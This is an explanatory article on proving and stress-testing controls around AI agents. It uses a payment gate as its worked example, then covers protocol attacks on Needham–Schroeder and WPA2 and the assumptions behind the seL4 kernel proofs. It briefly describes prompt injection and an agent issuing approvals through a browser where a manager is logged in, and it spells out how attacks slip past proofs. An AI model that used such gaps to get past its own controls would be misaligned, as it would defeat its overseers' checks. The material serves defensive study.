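# Formal verification and stress testing of controls on AI agents

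## What a proof establishes and what a stress test establishes

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by sending email, editing files, running code or moving money. It chooses each step based on the text it has read so far, which may contain mistakes or hostile instructions. Developers therefore add agent controls, which are mechanisms outside the language model that allow, block or limit the agent's actions. Examples include a permission check in front of a payment system and a monitor that stops confidential data from leaving a company.

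Developers have two main ways to find out whether a control works. Formal verification is a mathematical proof, usually checked by computer, that a program or a description of it has a stated property in every case the description allows. A stress test runs a system under difficult or hostile conditions to try to make it fail. In fuzzing, one form of stress test, a tool runs the program on a very large number of automatically generated inputs and checks for failures. In red teaming, another form, people or programs attack a system on its owner's behalf.

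A proof covers every case, but only for a mathematical description of the system, while a stress test checks the real system only in the cases testers ran. The difference is easiest to see in a control simple enough that its proof fits on one page.

### A gate on payments

Suppose a company lets an agent pay suppliers' invoices, but wants a person to approve any payment above 1,000 pounds before it goes out. A short program called a gate sits between the agent and the bank, and either releases or refuses each payment the agent requests. The gate is the agent control, and the rules it uses to decide are its policy.

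To prove anything about the gate, the company needs a specification, which is a precise statement of what the system must do or must never do. It also needs a model, the simplified mathematical description that the proof is about. In this model the life of the system is a sequence of actions, and two kinds of action matter:

- approve(p): a person approves the invoice from payee p.
- pay(p, a): the agent asks the gate to pay the amount a to payee p.

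The gate keeps a set A of approved payees, which starts empty. Its rule has three clauses:

1. On approve(p), add p to A.
2. On pay(p, a), release the money if a ≤ 1,000 or if p is in A; otherwise refuse.
3. On any other action, leave A as it is and release nothing.

The specification requires that, in every sequence of actions of any length, the gate releases more than 1,000 pounds to a payee only if that payee was approved earlier in the sequence.

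The formal model lets the agent request any payment at any moment, any number of times. The blog post *Can Formal Methods Apply to Agent Security?* recommends treating the language model as a process that can return any string, and verifying that the logic around it holds regardless. Such an analysis may find some attacks that no real language model would carry out. However, the proof needs no assumption about how the agent behaves under prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in data the agent reads are meant to make it act against its user's wishes. Hidden instructions can change which payments the agent requests, but the specification already covers all possible requests.

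The proof needs an attacker model, which is a set of assumptions about what the attacker can do. Here the attacker can control every word the agent reads and every request it makes, but cannot issue an approval, edit A or alter the gate's program. The proof also depends on a trusted base, which is everything assumed to be correct without proof: the compiler, the processor, the database that holds A and the software that checks the proof.

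There are infinitely many sequences, so the proof is by induction on their length. Along with the specification, it establishes that every payee in A was approved earlier in the sequence. Both statements hold for the empty sequence, because A is empty and no money has moved. Now assume both hold after n actions, and let one more action happen.

- If it is approve(p), then p enters A, and its approval has just taken place. No money moves.
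- If it is pay(p, a) with a at most 1,000, neither statement concerns it.
- If it is pay(p, a) with a above 1,000 and p in A, the gate releases the money. By the extra statement an approval of p came earlier, which is what the specification demands.
- If it is pay(p, a) with a above 1,000 and p outside A, the gate refuses and nothing changes.
- Any other action changes nothing.

Both statements therefore hold after n + 1 actions, and so after any number of actions. The extra statement is an invariant, and finding it takes most of the effort, since the specification alone is not enough to prove the third case. A gate that handles one request after another is a loop, and Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, called induction the only pattern of reasoning he knew of that copes with loops.

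Suppose a finance manager approves a printer's invoice for 1,200 pounds, and then a supplier's correction, a database error or an attacker's edit changes the figure to 12,000. The agent requests pay(printer, 12,000). Because the printer is in A, the gate releases the 12,000 pounds, although nobody approved that amount.

The proof is still correct, because an approval of that payee did come earlier. The action approve(p) records the payee but not the sum the manager saw, so the specification could not refer to that sum, and a payment of the wrong sum could not violate it. The fix is to record approve(p, a), make A a set of payee-sum pairs, and require the exact pair to be in A before releasing a large payment. The same induction works with pairs in place of payees, and the gate then refuses the payment of 12,000.

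Murray and van Oorschot (2018) argue in *BP*, a paper on the fine print of security proofs, that a proof is a deductive statement about a model, while the claim that a deployed system is secure is an empirical statement about the world. No event in the world can refute a sound proof, and for the same reason a proof alone cannot establish that a real system is secure. They also distinguish three meanings of "secure": that a system withstands the attacks that actually occur over some period, all possible attacks, or all attacks available to an attacker with specified powers. A security proof establishes the third, to the extent that its model is accurate. They suspect that readers without training in the field usually assume the second.

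### How machines carry out proofs

Three clauses fit on a page, but a real policy may have hundreds, and engineers hand most of the checking to software.

A model checker searches the states that a model can reach for a bad one. TLC, the checker for the specification language TLA+, covers every reachable state under every ordering of events, and when it finds a violation it prints the sequence of actions that leads there. With three payees the set A has only eight possible values and the search ends at once, but with thirty it has more than a billion. Donaldson (2026), who moved from formal methods to fuzzing, describes this exponential growth as the main limit of the technique. Engineers therefore often check only small instances, on the hypothesis that most defects show up in a small one. His group found real faults this way in the specification of SPIR-V, a language for graphics processors,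 but a bounded search cannot rule out a failure in a larger instance.

In interactive theorem proving, a person writes the argument and a program called a proof assistant checks each step. The best-known proof assistants are Isabelle, Lean and Rocq. The induction above would cover any number of payees in one proof. Writing such proofs is laborious, and Donaldson cites a study suggesting that the size of a proof grows with the square of the size of the statement. Language models have started to reduce this labour by proposing proofs. The proof assistant rejects the wrong ones, so nobody has to trust the language model. According to Donaldson, the big improvement came with the frontier models of late 2025.

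In solver-based checking, an engineer negates the property and uses an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver to check whether any values make the negation true. For the gate, these would be a set A, a payee and an amount for which the rule leads from a good state to a bad one. If no such values exist, the property holds. Verifiers such as Dafny generate the solver's queries from annotations that programmers write beside their code. The method saves labour, but Donaldson reports that renaming a variable can make a proof that used to succeed fail or time out.

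Solvers also raise false alarms. If the gate's specification omitted the invariant, a solver would report that A might contain a payee nobody had approved, even though the gate can never reach that state. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* describes a case in Dafny where the verifier reported that a list might be empty although the function had just found an element in it. A failed proof is therefore weak evidence of a fault compared with a failed test, which usually shows an actual fault.

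### What tests support

A single failure refutes a claim of safety. If a tester gets the gate to release 12,000 pounds without approval, the claim that it never does so is false, however many tests the gate passed earlier. Passing a test is much weaker evidence that the claim is true. As Dijkstra put it, testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their ...".

He based that remark on a calculation. His university had a machine with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit numbers. There are 2^54 possible multiplications, and trying them all at some tens of microseconds each would take more than 10,000 years. When there are few enough inputs to try them all, testing does prove the absence of bugs. The gate's comparison with 1,000 pounds takes a single number, and a computer can quickly test all 100 million amounts up to a million pounds in whole pence. Sequences of actions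 are much harder to test exhaustively, because even twenty possible actions give over 10^13 sequences of length ten.

When testers can only sample, statistics gives the strength of a clean result. Suppose they draw n sequences at random, run each one on the gate and see no failure. If every trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, a clean run has probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that probability drops to 5%:

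(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is close to 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this shortcut to surgeons for complications they have not yet met, provided n is above 30. For n = 1,000, the exact formula gives 0.00299, or one failure in about 334 trials. If the true rate were higher, a clean run of that length would occur less than 5% of the time. This is modest assurance for a payment gate, because a clean run of a thousand trials is compatible with almost 300 unapproved payments a year at a company that pays 100,000 large invoices annually. *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* (Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues) calculates that a bug affecting one input in 10,000 survives a thousand random tests about 90% of the time.

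Whether testing is enough depends on how low a failure rate it has to support. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* mentions two requirements. The software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor had to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands, and about 3,000 failure-free trials support that. Aircraft flight control may have to stay below 10^-9 failures per hour. Setting 3/n equal to 10^-9 gives 3 × 10^9 failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years on one machine or 34 years on ten thousand machines running at once.

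Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, looked for a way around this at NASA and found none. They tried models that extrapolate from how quickly testers find and remove bugs. For one program in their data, by the model's estimate, testers would have to remove 23 bugs before the failure rate was low enough, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Their calculation also assumes a constant probability of failure per input, which makes the problem easier than it is.

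All of these figures hold only if the test cases have the same statistical properties as the inputs in real use, as Littlewood and Wright state. An attacker deliberately breaks that condition. Suppose the gate mishandles one payee name in a trillion. The chance that a thousand random tests include that name is one in a billion, and honest suppliers will very probably never use it. An attacker who has found the name can send it every time, which makes the failure rate under attack 1. The 3/n bound still holds for inputs drawn the way the testers drew theirs, but it doesn't limit the failure rate under this attack.

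Red teams address this difficulty by choosing inputs as an attacker would. Their attempts are not independent draws from a known distribution, so a clean exercise does not give a 3/n bound on the failure rate. It shows that a particular team, with the time and access it had, found nothing.

Testers also need a way to tell right outcomes from wrong ones, which they call an oracle. If they use the specification from the proof as the oracle, a mistake in it can affect the test too. If the company's testers had judged the original gate by its original specification, they would have passed the payment of 12,000 pounds, because an approval of the payee came first. They would have recorded a failure only if they had asked what the manager meant to approve.

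### Five places where a proved system can fail

The repaired gate, which matches both payee and amount, can still fail even if its proof is sound. The fault can lie in the property, the formal model, the attacker model, the code or the trusted base.

The property may be wrong, or a needed one may be missing. After one approval of 1,200 pounds to the printer, the repaired gate will pay the printer that amount twice, or fifty times, because an approval precedes each payment. It will also pay a 5,000-pound bill without any approval if the agent splits it into five payments of 1,000 pounds. The specification allows both outcomes, although the company wanted neither. A proof assistant does not help because, as Donaldson stresses, a checker cannot catch a mistake in the statement it checks. He advises people to review and test specifications, including by fuzzing.

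A real example is leftpad, a tiny function that adds characters to the left of a text until it reaches a given length. Programmers have published versions in many languages, each with a machine-checked proof of correctness. If the word "résumé" is stored with each accent as a separate symbol after its letter and padded to a length of ten, a reader sees six letters and expects four padding characters. The proved versions in Java, Haskell and Lean add two, and the Rust version, run on the bytes of the text, adds none. On a treble clef sign, Java also gives a different result from Haskell and Lean. All the proofs are valid, but each specification refers to the length of the text, which the languages measure in different units (bytes, 16-bit units or Unicode code points). Running several versions on one input and treating any disagreement as a fault is called differential testing, and here it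 exposes within minutes an ambiguity that none of the proofs revealed. An unproved version in Swift, written by ChatGPT, gave the expected result on all six texts in the same trial, because Swift counts the characters a reader sees.

The model may leave out something that matters, as the original gate's model left out the approved amount. The repaired model still has an omission, because it treats pay(p, a) as one indivisible step. A real gate may look up the invoice, compare it with the approval, and then look it up again to instruct the bank. If the amount changes between the two readings, the gate pays an amount it did not check. A model can also omit details at a much lower level than its designers were considering. Murray and van Oorschot imagine a proof about which parts of a processor's cache a short piece of code can alter. The proof would have seemed reasonable until January 2018,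 when the disclosure of the Spectre attack showed that processors execute instructions speculatively and leave traces in the cache that such a model omitted.

An attacker may have powers that the attacker model excludes. The gate's proof assumes that no attacker can issue an approval, but someone with the finance manager's stolen password can, and so can an agent that operates a browser in which the manager is still logged in. The gate processes these as ordinary approvals, and the proof still holds for them. Murray and van Oorschot point to a proof that programs on a family of ARM processors cannot leak information to one another. Its model includes registers and memory but no clock, so it doesn't cover an attacker who measures time. They see a moral hazard here, because a prover who is stuck can always finish by assuming a weaker attacker.

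The code may differ from the model. In the model, an amount can be a number of any size. In the program, it may be a 32-bit count of pence, whose largest value is a little under 21.5 million pounds. A bigger invoice can wrap round to a negative number, which passes a limit of 1,000. Amrollahi and colleagues describe a real error of this kind that remained in the binary search of Java's standard library for nearly a decade because no test used an array large enough to trigger it. The code can also depart from the model if a colleague later adds a second payment route that never calls the gate. That route is outside the verification boundary, the line between code that a proof covers and code that it does not. Sometimes the model differs from the real system from the start. Two cryptographers who analysed WireGuard, a protocol for private network connections, added a message to it so that standard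 proof techniques would apply. Their theorem applies to the altered protocol, and it left outsiders unsure whether the original had a weakness or was merely awkward to analyse.

The trusted base may contain a fault. Even if the gate's source code is perfect, the compiler can translate it wrongly. Donaldson took up fuzzing partly because audiences kept asking whether they could trust the compilers beneath his verification tool. A fuzzer his student built then found more than 50 bugs in compilers for one graphics-programming language. He and others have since used fuzzing to find bugs in Dafny's compiler and in commercial equivalence checkers, which engineers rely on to approve hardware designs. He is unsure how much danger such bugs pose in practice. The trusted base also includes hardware. In a row-hammer attack, rapid access to one row of memory flips bits in a neighbouring row, and one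 flipped bit in the wrong place would add an unapproved payee to A.

A proof that leaves five openings is still useful because, as Murray and van Oorschot describe, it narrows the search for flaws to its assumptions. An auditor of the gate doesn't need to check whether some ordering of requests defeats the rule, because the proof rules that out, and can instead examine who can issue approvals and what the database does between two reads. By comparison, they argue, the assurance from fuzzing depends on the deployed program never entering a state the fuzzer did not visit, which they think is extremely unlikely for any sizeable program. Even an unfinished proof is useful, because someone has to write down what an approval covers in order to attempt it.

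They sort a proof's assumptions by who can control them. Some are conditions the operator can impose, such as denying the agent write access to A. Some are expectations about attackers, whom the operator can't control. The rest are beliefs about the domain, for instance that a memory cell changes only when a program writes to it.

They leave open how much a proof is worth once one of its assumptions has failed, though they expect it to be worth something. The payment gate is a small example that supports this. With the payee-only model, the company could lose 10,800 pounds to an altered invoice, but as long as the proof's other assumptions held, it still ruled out any large payment to a payee whom no one had ever approved.

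## Needham–Schroeder and WPA2: protocols attacked after they had been proved

The payment gate is an invented example, but cryptographic protocols provide real ones. In these protocols, two computers exchange a short, fixed series of messages to verify each other's identity and agree on secret keys over a network that outsiders can read and tamper with. Some are hardly longer than the gate's rule, and researchers have been proving properties of them since the 1980s. Two of the proved protocols later turned out to be vulnerable, and the published analyses are detailed enough to trace each attack to a particular assumption or omission in the proof.

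### Three messages from 1978

Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder set out the principles of such protocols in a 1978 paper that Paulson calls a classic (*Verifying cryptographic protocols, I*, 2022). One of their protocols uses public-key encryption. Each participant has a public key, which anyone can look up and use to encrypt a message, and a secret key, which is needed to decrypt it. The protocol also uses nonces, random numbers that a participant generates for a single run.

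Write enc(B: x) for a message x encrypted with B's public key. An initiator A who wants to open a session with a responder B proceeds as follows:

1. A → B: enc(B: Na, A). A sends a fresh nonce Na and its own name.
2. B → A: enc(A: Na, Nb). B returns Na together with a fresh nonce of its own, Nb.
3. A → B: enc(B: Nb). A returns Nb.

Only B can decrypt the opening message, so when Na comes back, A concludes that B is there. B draws the same conclusion about A when Nb comes back, since only A can decrypt the reply.

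In 1989 Michael Burrows, Martín Abadi and Needham published a logic for analysing protocols. Its formulas express what a participant is entitled to believe, and its rules derive further beliefs from each message that arrives. For example, if a message contains a nonce that A has just generated, A may believe that the message is recent. Under these rules, after the three messages above, A and B may each regard the nonces as secrets shared with the other. The logic deals with the beliefs of trustworthy participants and does not account for a participant who follows the protocol and then misuses what he learns from it.

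### Lowe's attack

The Needham–Schroeder public-key protocol went unbroken for 17 years, until Lowe described an attack on it in a short note in 1995. Lowe's *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* then showed how a model checker finds the attack and how to repair the protocol.

The attacker, Z, is an ordinary user of the network with a key pair of his own. A opens a session with Z, as A might with any other user, and Z uses that session to pose as A in a second session with B. With Z(A) standing for Z posing as A, the messages of the two sessions interleave like this:

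1. A → Z: enc(Z: Na, A). A starts a session with Z.
2. Z(A) → B: enc(B: Na, A). Z decrypts the message, encrypts the contents again with B's key and sends them to B.
3. B → Z(A): enc(A: Na, Nb). B answers. Z intercepts the answer but cannot read it.
4. Z → A: enc(A: Na, Nb). Z passes the answer on to A unchanged. It has exactly the form that A expects from Z.
5. A → Z: enc(Z: Nb). A decrypts it and returns Nb to Z.
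6. Z(A) → B: enc(B: Nb). Z now knows Nb and completes the session with B.

B believes A has opened a session, although A has never contacted B. If B is a bank and A is a customer, Z can give the bank instructions in the customer's name.

The attack doesn't break any encryption. In step 5, A decrypts a message for Z, because A has chosen to talk to Z and Z is dishonest. The attack therefore drops the assumption that every participant is honest. Lowe calls the 1989 derivation an incorrect proof. One could also read it as a correct derivation for a network whose users are all honest, in which case the fault would be in the attacker model and not the logic. The distinction would have made little difference to a bank that relied on the protocol, since a network open to commercial users cannot keep dishonest ones out.

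### The Dolev–Yao attacker and a search by machine

To find such attacks mechanically, Lowe needed an attacker model that allowed for them. His intruder can overhear or intercept any message, replay messages it can't read, and take part in the protocol as a normal user. This is a version of the Dolev–Yao attacker, named after Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao, whose work in the early 1980s introduced the symbolic treatment of cryptography. *A Generic Methodology for the Modular Verification of Security Protocol Implementations* (Arquint, Mehta and colleagues, 2022) describes this attacker as having full control over the network and performing cryptographic operations on symbolic terms, which stand in for strings of bits.

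Lowe's rules for what the attacker can produce from the set S of everything he has seen or knew at the start are short enough to list:

- He can produce any message in S.
- If he can produce x and y, he can produce the joined message (x, y).
- If he can produce (x, y), he can produce x and he can produce y.
- If he can produce x and a key k, he can produce enc(k: x).
- If he can produce enc(k: x) and the key that decrypts it, he can produce x.

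The list contains no rule for guessing a key or for altering an encrypted message without decrypting it. The model gives the attacker full control of the network but assumes that encryption is perfect. Paulson justifies this assumption by arguing that no protocol could be secure with broken encryption, and that the attacks of interest are those that bypass the encryption.

FDR, the tool Lowe used, is a model checker for CSP, a notation that describes a system as a set of processes exchanging events. Meadows recalls in *Analyzing the Needham-Schroeder Public Key Protocol* that earlier work on automated protocol analysis had mostly built special-purpose tools. FDR was a general checker that others had applied to distributed databases and puzzles. It compares the sequences of events a system can perform with those a specification allows, and reports any that the specification forbids.

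Lowe gave FDR a very small system with one initiator, one responder and the intruder. The initiator and responder had one nonce each, so each could take part in only one run. His first specification requires that A commits to a session with B only if B has taken part in a run with A, and FDR confirmed it. His second is the same with A and B swapped, and FDR found a violation that had been possible since the protocol was published in 1978. The violation came after eight events, two for A's decision to contact Z and six for the intruder's interceptions and forgeries.

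Lowe says a typical check takes under two minutes. The search succeeded partly because it was fast, but also because Lowe modelled the intruder as a legitimate user whom A might contact. If he had modelled the intruder as an outsider, the same search would presumably have found no attack.

### From a small model to any number of users

Lowe's repair adds one name. In the second message B now includes its own identity:

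B → A: enc(A: Na, Nb, B)

In step 4 of the attack, A would then decrypt a message naming B while expecting one naming Z, and would stop.

FDR found no attack on the repaired protocol in the small system. That left open whether an attack might be possible with more users, or with more runs by the same users. This is the limit of bounded model checking that Donaldson described. Lowe overcame it with a hand-written proof that any attack on a large system would imply an attack on the small one.

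His argument depends on a theorem about challenges. Suppose A sends a fresh nonce N in a message meant for B, and the attacker has to produce a reply containing N. If the attacker can't read N or the reply directly from A's message, he has to replay an encrypted part of that message at the same position in another run of the protocol, and obtain N or the reply from a later message of that run.

An attacker who poses as B to A holds enc(B: Na, A) but cannot decrypt it. By the theorem, he must replay it to B as an opening message and use B's answer. This takes only one more run, with B as responder, so any such attack would already fit in the small system, where FDR had found none.

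The case where an attacker poses as A towards B, as in 1995, can be ruled out without FDR. The attacker holds enc(A: Na, Nb, B) and cannot decrypt that either, so he must replay it to A as the second message of a run that A started. Because the message contains B's name, A accepts it only if A believes it is talking to B. But then A really is running the protocol with B, so B is right to believe that it is running the protocol with A.

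Lowe also had to show that several intruders working together could not succeed where a single intruder would fail. He took any successful attack by several intruders and replaced all their identities, keys and nonces with those of one intruder. Honest participants do not act on the particular value of someone else's nonce, so each run goes through as before, and the single intruder achieves the same result.

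Lowe's result covers a system of any size, provided that secret keys stay secret, nonces are fresh, the encrypted parts of differently numbered messages never look alike, and the attacker cannot alter an encrypted message without decrypting it. The last condition can fail in practice. Under cipher block chaining, a common way to encrypt a long message piece by piece, an attacker can in some circumstances cut an encrypted message into smaller valid ones, and Lowe states that his proof does not hold there. A program could therefore implement the three repaired messages exactly as written and still not be covered by the proof, because of the mode of encryption it uses.

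Later work addressed some of these conditions. Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner (2008) proved the repaired protocol secure against arbitrary active attacks when built from standard cryptographic components that have their own security proofs, which removes much of the idealisation. Arquint and colleagues verified implementations of the protocol in Go and C. In their version, each message includes its own number inside the encryption, so the code enforces the condition that messages never look alike. They cite two coding errors that a proof about a design would miss: Heartbleed, where a programmer omitted a bounds check, and a messaging library whose programmers accidentally left out steps of the protocol.

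### WPA2's handshake and its two proofs

Lowe's attack used an ability that the attacker model had excluded. The attack on WPA2, a Wi-Fi security protocol, stayed within the attacker model but used behaviour that the model of the protocol had left out.

When a phone or laptop (the client) joins a Wi-Fi network, it runs a four-way handshake with the router (the access point). Both start from a shared secret, which in a home network comes from the Wi-Fi password.

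1. The access point sends a nonce.
2. The client generates its own nonce, computes a session key from the shared secret and both nonces, and sends its nonce back.
3. The access point computes the same session key and sends the client a group key, used for broadcast traffic.
4. The client confirms.

Every message after the first carries an integrity code computed with the session key, so an outsider cannot forge it. A device derives the session key before installing it, and encrypts ordinary traffic with the key only after installing it. The client installs the key after message 3, and the access point installs it after message 4.

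In 2005 Changhua He and colleagues published a proof about this handshake, using a logic designed for combining proofs of separate protocols. According to *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020), the proof covered simplified models of the four-way handshake, the shorter handshake that distributes new group keys, and TLS, the protocol behind secure web pages, which some networks use to set up the shared secret. It showed that certain invariants hold for each protocol and still hold when the protocols run together. These invariants were then used to derive authentication, meaning that each side can be sure of the other's identity, and confidentiality, meaning that the session key stays secret.

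The encryption that uses the session key had its own proof. In WPA2's main scheme, CCMP, the sender numbers its packets with a counter and produces from the key and the counter a string of bits called a keystream, which it combines with the packet by exclusive-or. The scheme is secure as long as no counter value occurs twice under the same key. If it does, the keystream s is the same for two packets p1 and p2, and an eavesdropper who records both ciphertexts can compute

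(p1 ⊕ s) ⊕ (p2 ⊕ s) = p1 ⊕ p2.

The keystream has dropped out. An eavesdropper who can guess p1, which may be a routine request with predictable contents, then knows p2.

One proof showed that the handshake produces a secret key, and another showed that the encryption is safe as long as the counter never repeats. Neither showed that a client running the handshake would keep the counter from repeating.

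### A repeated message

*Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef and Piessens, 2017) showed that the counter values could repeat. Because wireless networks lose messages, the standard requires an access point that receives no confirmation to resend message 3. A client that receives message 3 again reinstalls the session key, which resets the counter to its starting value. An attacker between the two devices only needs to hold back the client's confirmation and let the access point retransmit. The client then encrypts new packets with counter values it has already used.

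Vanhoef, in a white paper also titled *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, reports that every Wi-Fi device they tested was open to some variant. Under CCMP an attacker could decrypt and replay packets, and under two other encryption schemes in the standard he could forge them as well. Clients on Linux and Android 6 did worst. They replaced the session key with a key consisting entirely of zeros, apparently because programmers had followed a remark in the standard suggesting that devices clear part of the key from memory after installing it. Windows and iOS, on the other hand, resisted the attack on the four-way handshake because they ignored repeated copies of message 3, in violation of the standard. (They were still vulnerable through the group-key handshake.)

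The attack did not contradict the theorems about the session key, because the attacker never learns that key and cannot pose as either party in the handshake. The 2005 proofs missed the attack, Vanhoef explains, because they do not model when a device installs the key. The text of the standard may have contributed, since the original amendment gave pseudocode for how to process handshake messages but not for when to process them. A later amendment precisely describes the client's states and explicitly allows a client that has finished the handshake to accept message 3 again.

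Cremers and colleagues identify three simplifications in the 2005 model, each of which alone would have hidden the attack. The model left out the properties of the encryption layer. It left out every counter except a sequence number for group keys. And it assumed that every message in a handshake occurs once and in order, which ruled out retransmission. Cremers and colleagues also note an exception to the claim that all the theorems survived. The main results on secrecy and authentication stood, but one supporting invariant, that the group-key number only ever increases, does not hold for devices that follow the standard.

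### Putting the missing behaviour into the model

The first repairs rested on informal argument. Vanhoef and Piessens proposed countermeasures in 2017, and the standards body, IEEE, adopted a slightly different fix. A year later, in *Release the Kraken*, Vanhoef and Piessens (2018) bypassed that fix by combining handshake messages with the messages a client exchanges when it wakes from a power-saving mode. The client would install a new group key and then reinstall an older one. They also found the same weakness in two further handshakes, concluded that "preventing key reinstallations is harder than expected", and called for formal models of the standard.

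Cremers and colleagues answered that call by modelling the protocol in Tamarin, a prover that assumes a Dolev–Yao attacker and either proves a property or produces a sequence of steps that violates it. Their model has seven kinds of state machine, covering the four-way handshake, the group-key handshake and the power-saving mode. It allows any number of clients, access points and concurrent sessions between them, and messages can arrive more than once wherever the standard permits it. The attacker may also obtain some participants' shared secrets, for example by watching someone type a password.

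Cremers and colleagues departed most from earlier work in how they modelled encryption. In a standard Dolev–Yao model, encryption is perfect and doesn't weaken when a counter repeats, so an attacker gains nothing from a reset. They added a rule that an attacker who holds two different messages encrypted with the same key and the same counter value learns the key. A real attacker would usually learn less, but the exaggeration is safe in a proof because any property that holds against the stronger attacker also holds against the weaker one.

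They then used the known attacks to test the model. When the model left out the countermeasures, Tamarin found that key reinstallation could break key secrecy. This check, which the 2005 model would have failed, is useful for any model made after an attack, because a model that cannot reproduce the attack gives no evidence that a fix prevents it.

The proofs succeeded with two countermeasures from Vanhoef and Piessens in place. The client must not reset the counter of a key that is already installed, and it must delete its group key before entering power-saving mode. Then the shared secret, the session key and the group keys stay secret unless the attacker has obtained the relevant shared secrets by other means, and each side's completed handshake corresponds to exactly one handshake by the other. Tamarin proved all but three of the roughly 70 lemmas automatically, and the whole analysis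 takes around two hours on an eight-core machine. Nearly all of that time is spent on two lemmas stating that neither side ever reuses a counter value, a property that earlier analyses had omitted.

The second countermeasure is meant to stop an attacker from making a client reinstall a group key and so accept old broadcast messages again, but Cremers and colleagues neither proved that such reinstallations are impossible nor found any. In their model a client remembers only its latest group key, and they note that it might have to keep track of several to prevent reinstallations. The question deserved more work, because the trick that defeated the official fix in 2018 brought back an older group key. Their theorems on key secrecy do not depend on the answer.

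The proof also covers only the design of the protocol, not the chips and programs that implement it. It therefore did not protect users from Kr00k, a flaw in some Wi-Fi chips, which went on encrypting and transmitting messages after a client had disconnected. Cremers and colleagues point out that Kr00k does not contradict their analysis, because the standard does not require that behaviour.

### Using the attacker model to generate tests

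One way to cover implementations is to verify the code, as Arquint and colleagues did. Dupressoir, Gordon and colleagues (2013) had earlier done this for C code in *Guiding a General-Purpose C Verifier to Prove Cryptographic Protocols*. They represented the attacker as a separate program consisting only of calls to a fixed list of functions that let it encrypt and decrypt, send and receive network messages, start new sessions and take over participants. Their proof covers every such program. Verifying code this way takes considerable labour, though, and most code in use has no such proof.

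Fuzzing takes less effort, but a conventional fuzzer does badly on protocols. It changes bits at random, and a random change to an encrypted or authenticated message almost always makes the receiver reject it. Lowe's attack would be nearly impossible to find this way, because all six of its messages are well formed and correctly encrypted. The harm comes from which contents are sent to whom and in what order.

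A fuzzer can instead generate sequences of the attacker's operations. In step 2 of Lowe's attack, for example, the attacker decrypts a message, encrypts its contents with a different key and sends the result to somebody else. Max Ammann, Lucca Hirschi and Steve Kremer built tlspuffin, a fuzzer that works this way, and described it in *DY Fuzzing* (2024), where DY stands for Dolev–Yao. Each test case is a symbolic execution of the protocol with the attacker's moves written as terms. The fuzzer mutates the terms and the order of the steps, translates the result into bytes, and runs it against a real program. In tests on three widely used TLS implementations, it found four previously unknown vulnerabilities.

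Such a fuzzer takes its choice of moves from the attacker model but runs the real code, including any retransmission or counter handling that a designer forgot to model. It would report a fault like the one in WPA2 only if its oracle checked that no counter value is used twice with the same key. A client that resets its counter does not crash, and both sides still agree on the key, so a tool that looked only for crashes and disagreement between the parties would miss the fault.

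## The seL4 kernel: a red team tests a verified isolation boundary

Researchers proved properties of the C code of seL4, an operating-system kernel, whereas the Tamarin proof of WPA2 covered only the protocol's design. The US defence research agency DARPA then had professional attackers try to break into aircraft running seL4, and in one exercise gave them full control of a program on board.

### What the kernel does

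A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the processor and memory, so a fault in it can undo every protection above it. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, says that mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code and that Linux has about ten critical exploits a year. seL4 is a microkernel of about 10,000 lines that provides little more than threads, memory protection and message passing. File systems, network software and device drivers run above it as ordinary programs, each in its own compartment, called a component.

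A program on seL4 can act on an object, such as a page of memory or a message channel, only through a capability, which combines a reference to the object with a set of rights over it. A program without a capability for another component's memory cannot read or change that memory. The capabilities in a system therefore determine which components can affect which others, and engineers summarise them in an access-control policy. A component can also run a whole Linux system in a virtual machine, so old software with unknown flaws can run beside software that engineers trust.

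### What the team proved

The seL4 team completed its first proof, of functional correctness, in July 2009. It shows that the C code behaves only in ways the specification allows, a relation called refinement. Lowe's tool FDR checks the same relation between a small protocol model and its specification, but for seL4, people constructed the proof in the proof assistant Isabelle. Because of refinement, any rule that every behaviour in the specification obeys also holds for the code, so later proofs can work with the simpler specification.

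The next theorems concern isolation. Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, explain them with a component A that may send messages to a component B and has no other authority:

- Authority confinement: however the system develops, A never gains more authority than the policy gives it.
- Integrity: whatever A does, it can change only its own data and B's thread state and message buffer.
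- Confidentiality: if the policy allows no flow of information from a third component C to A, directly or through others, A learns nothing about C.

The team also built separate tools that prove, for each compiled kernel, that the binary behaves as the C proofs assume. According to *The seL4 verification project*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group that created the kernel, this proof covers ARMv7 and 64-bit RISC-V processors. On those processors, the compiler no longer has to be trusted.

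### Assumptions, cost and record

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what remains in the trusted base:

- Assembly code: about 340 lines on ARM, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel, are correct.
- Hardware: the processor works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- Caches and address-translation buffers: the assembly code manages them correctly, and they don't alter the kernel's behaviour.
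- Boot code: about 1,200 lines bring the kernel into a correct initial state.
- Virtual memory: the team has identified every condition under which the kernel's own memory accesses behave normally. Isabelle checks that the kernel meets the listed conditions, but not that the list is complete.
- Direct memory access: devices that can write to memory without going through the processor are absent or well behaved.
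- Side channels: for confidentiality only, the hardware model contains every route by which information can travel. The Foundation states that this one is false.

The theorems also place conditions on the configuration. For example, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, integrity requires that isolated components have no write access to each other, and confidentiality holds only between the scheduler's security domains, not between arbitrary threads.

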